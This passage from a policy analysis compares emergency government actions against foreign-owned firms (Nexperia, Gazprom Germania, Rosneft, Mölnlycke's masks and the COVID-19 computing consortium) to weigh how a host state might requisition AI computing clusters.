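Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. In 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, became convinced that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. Karremans explained his reasons to parliament in a letter of 14 October, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025).

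On 30 September Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers order businesses to keep goods available for an emergency, even one that hasn't begun. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the act came into force in 1952 and no minister had used it before. Karremans kept the order secret because it was commercially sensitive, but other people revealed it 12 days later.

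The day before the order, the United States had added to the pressure on the company by extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Wingtech's. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any other country.

The order froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staffing for up to a year. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future in Europe, but ordinary production could continue. The order was therefore a direction to the company, consisting mostly of restrictions. In a second letter, on 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) denied that the state had taken control of Nexperia and compared its role to a supervisor's.

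Control changed hands through a court instead. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the firm. The chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote, and put all but one of the shares under an independent custodian. The ministry treats these measures as legally separate from its order, but they did far more to remove the owner's control than the 1952 act had.

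China answered on 4 October by requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, then package and test them. The licence rule left customers short of chips, and some had to halt production. The Dutch government's influence over the head office didn't give it a way to finish the chips. In late October Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its own factory in Dongguan, in southern China, after a dispute over payment.

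On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to restart exports. Karremans suspended the order 18 days later, after China had begun granting permission for exports. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the Chinese measures "a show of goodwill". Nexperia still has to tell the ministry if it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

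Because the Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in place, the dispute continued after the order was suspended. Wingtech has since sued Nexperia and others in China for 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion), according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Both outlets are Chinese state media, but their reports of the legal steps rest on Wingtech's own account.

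In November 2026 Nexperia brought its own $2 billion claim against Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim. Later that month the Enterprise Chamber put new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, and Wingtech's shares, which had already lost most of their value that year, fell again (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors who might buy a minority or majority stake. Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

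In practice, the company has already split. A host government should expect the same outcome if it acts against one half of a business whose other half depends on another state. An AI cluster in Norway with a control plane in America is such a business, and its American half could stop cooperating much faster than a chip factory could.

### Germany's trusteeships over Gazprom and Rosneft

Gazprom Germania owned gas traders and storage sites, including Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden. On 1 April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its Russian parent announced that it had given up the company. An obscure Russian firm had acquired it and ordered its liquidation without the approval that German investment rules required.

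The German economy ministry put the company under trusteeship on 4 April, using existing foreign trade law. Under a trusteeship, the owner keeps title to the shares, but the trustee exercises the voting rights and can replace the managers. The ministry appointed the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated the energy market, as trustee.

Gazprom had abandoned Gazprom Germania, so the Russian government responded instead. In May it banned dealings with the company and most of its subsidiaries, which cut off their Russian gas. Germany had the storage sites, staff and contracts, but it had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. The Indian gas company GAIL also lost cargoes that a Gazprom Germania subsidiary had agreed to supply. Germany nationalised the company that November, under the new name SEFE, and the European Commission approved up to €6.3 billion of state capital for it.

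The German government moved more slowly with Rosneft. The Russian oil company's German subsidiaries held shares in three refineries and accounted for about 12% of the country's refining capacity. During 2022 banks, insurers and suppliers became increasingly unwilling to deal with them, and the government feared that the refineries would stop operating. In May the Bundestag had changed a 1975 energy security law to allow trusteeships over critical energy companies. The ministry used this power on 16 September to place the subsidiaries under trusteeship.

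Rosneft sued, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court dismissed its case in March 2023. Each trusteeship order lasts at most six months, but the ministry renewed it for the sixth time in September 2025. By then the trusteeship had lasted three years, and Rosneft was still the legal owner. Refineries can at least switch suppliers. The one at Schwedt, near the Polish border, replaced Russian pipeline oil with crude delivered through German and Polish ports and from Kazakhstan.

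Host governments may find trusteeship attractive for AI because the owner keeps title, which weakens any claim that the state has expropriated the company, and the company's contracts stay in force. It would work best on a local operator like Nscale's Norwegian company. If a government put an American cloud company's local subsidiary under trusteeship, the parent could still withdraw its software, much as Russia withdrew its gas.

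### Masks in a French warehouse

In early 2020, hospitals in several European countries were running out of face masks. On 3 March, the French government issued a decree under its health powers to requisition stocks, and later extended it. The decree covered high-filtration masks held by any company or public body, and surgical masks held by manufacturers and distributors. It made no exception for foreign-owned stock or stock in transit.

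Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical company, supplied much of southern and western Europe from a warehouse in Lyon. Two days after the decree, French authorities requisitioned several million of its masks there. The company had already promised many of them to customers in other countries, including Italy, where the epidemic was then at its worst. Around the same time, Valmy, a French manufacturer, dropped a large order from Britain's National Health Service so that it could comply with the decree.

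Mölnlycke objected, and the Swedish government pressed France to release the masks. Within about a month, France agreed to release two million of them to Italy and Spain. Germany had also restricted exports of protective equipment. The European Commission responded in mid-March with a licensing system for exports from the EU, and pushed member states to drop their restrictions on exports to one another.

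This is the most direct evidence that a European government will requisition an ally's property in an emergency. It's also the easiest kind of requisition, because a mask works without its maker's permission and officials can get the whole stock by taking control of the warehouse.

The case is more worrying for customers than for owners. France could pay Mölnlycke for the masks, but that did not help an Italian hospital that was still waiting for them. Requisitioning a cluster would have a similar effect, because computing services routinely cross borders. If Norway took a fifth of the chips at a site that served all of northern Europe, a Danish hospital or a Swedish bank might lose its service even though no government had decided to cut it off.

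### Computing time in the same pandemic

In March 2020, researchers also wanted computing time to screen possible drugs and model how the virus spread. They got it without a requisition, through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced on 22 March. The consortium was a partnership of American government laboratories, universities and companies, including IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

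Consortium members volunteered time on their machines. Researchers anywhere could submit a single proposal, which a panel of experts reviewed, and the consortium matched successful projects with suitable machines, often within days. The owners kept control of their systems, and their staff helped the researchers use them, which a requisition order could not have guaranteed.

The consortium began with about 330 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). It grew to 43 members and roughly 600 petaflops, and supported about a hundred projects. Britain's public research funder joined within months. In Italy, the energy company Eni lent its supercomputer to a European project. The project used it and a public machine to test some 70 billion molecules against the virus's proteins in 60 hours.

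The consortium's approach might not work as well again. Much of the capacity belonged to public laboratories, whose governments could set their priorities anyway. The companies gave away a small share of what they had, at a time when few of them were turning customers away for lack of chips. If every large AI cluster were fully booked when a crisis began, owners would have to turn away paying customers to donate computing time. A similar consortium would also be of little use in a war, since a company willing to help find a vaccine may still refuse to help choose targets.

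In 2021 the US government published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a standing group of computer owners and experts who would agree in advance to help in an emergency. The government compared the reserve to the merchant ships that support the armed forces in wartime.

Governments have occasionally used emergency measures to shut down private computers rather than to use their computing capacity. During an electricity shortage in January 2022, Kosovo banned cryptocurrency mining and its police seized several hundred mining machines. The same month, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off power to miners.

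In March 2022, as Western technology companies were leaving Russia, the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Russian officials were considering taking over servers the companies had left behind. This was only a proposal, and Russia was not acting as an ally of the owners.

None of these cases is a precedent for an allied government running its own work on a company's chips against the company's will, so a host that tried it would have to work out the practical details itself.

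### Comparing the cases

| Case | Owner's home state | Legal tool | Time from trigger to order | What the government lacked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Steel | China | New act | 12 days | Money, and some critical staff |
| Nexperia | China | 1952 act, never used before | Not public | The factories in China |
| Gazprom Germania | Russia | Existing foreign trade law | 3 days | Russian gas |
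| Rosneft's German companies | Russia | 1975 act, amended that year | Several months | A secure supply of crude oil |
| Mölnlycke's masks | Sweden | Health powers and a new decree | 2 days from the decree | Nothing needed to use them |

Every company takeover in the table involved a Chinese or Russian owner. European governments already distrusted both countries, and two of the owners belonged to the Russian state, which had just invaded Ukraine. British ministers insisted that Jingye's nationality had nothing to do with their decision. That may well be true, since they would have been just as unhappy if an Indian or American owner had closed the furnaces, but it was surely easier to bar Jingye's managers from the site than it would have been to bar Microsoft's.

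Norway's veto of Rolls-Royce's engine sale is a partial exception, but the British company kept its property, and Norway was worried about the Russian buyer.

Governments acted quickly under both old and new laws. The Dutch minister used a forgotten act from 1952 as quickly as Germany used its regular foreign trade law, and Britain passed a new act within two weeks of discovering that it needed one. A law already in force allows more secrecy, because a minister can sign an order before the owner hears of it. Parliament's debate on British Steel gave Jingye hours of public warning. The warning did no harm at a steelworks, but an AI developer could have used the time to withdraw every key from a cluster.

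New laws fit the problem better than old ones. The British act provided for the government to hire people, make payments and give orders to third parties. The Dutch act let the minister stop Nexperia from moving assets, but it gave him no effective way to respond to China.

China's countermeasure came four days after the Dutch order, and Russia's came about five weeks after the first German one. Both governments withheld something that the host couldn't quickly replace. The United States could withhold even more from a host that took over an American AI cluster, including logins, encryption keys and future chip deliveries. It would also have stronger reasons for restraint, particularly if the two countries were fighting a war together. These cases provide very little evidence of whether it would retaliate or hold back, because no home state in the table was a military ally of the host. Sweden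 was a fellow EU member, but it joined NATO only in 2024.

Five cases are too few to estimate how likely a requisition is, and they are not a random sample. Open confrontations produce laws, lawsuits and news stories, but if a minister quietly telephones a company and gets what the government needs, there may be no public record. Allies probably settle most of their disputes that way.

Nobody yet knows what compensation Jingye will receive or who will end up owning Nexperia. A large arbitration award to Jingye might make future ministers more reluctant to bar an owner from its own site. If Jingye got nothing, American cloud companies would have good reason to ask for compensation terms before they build.
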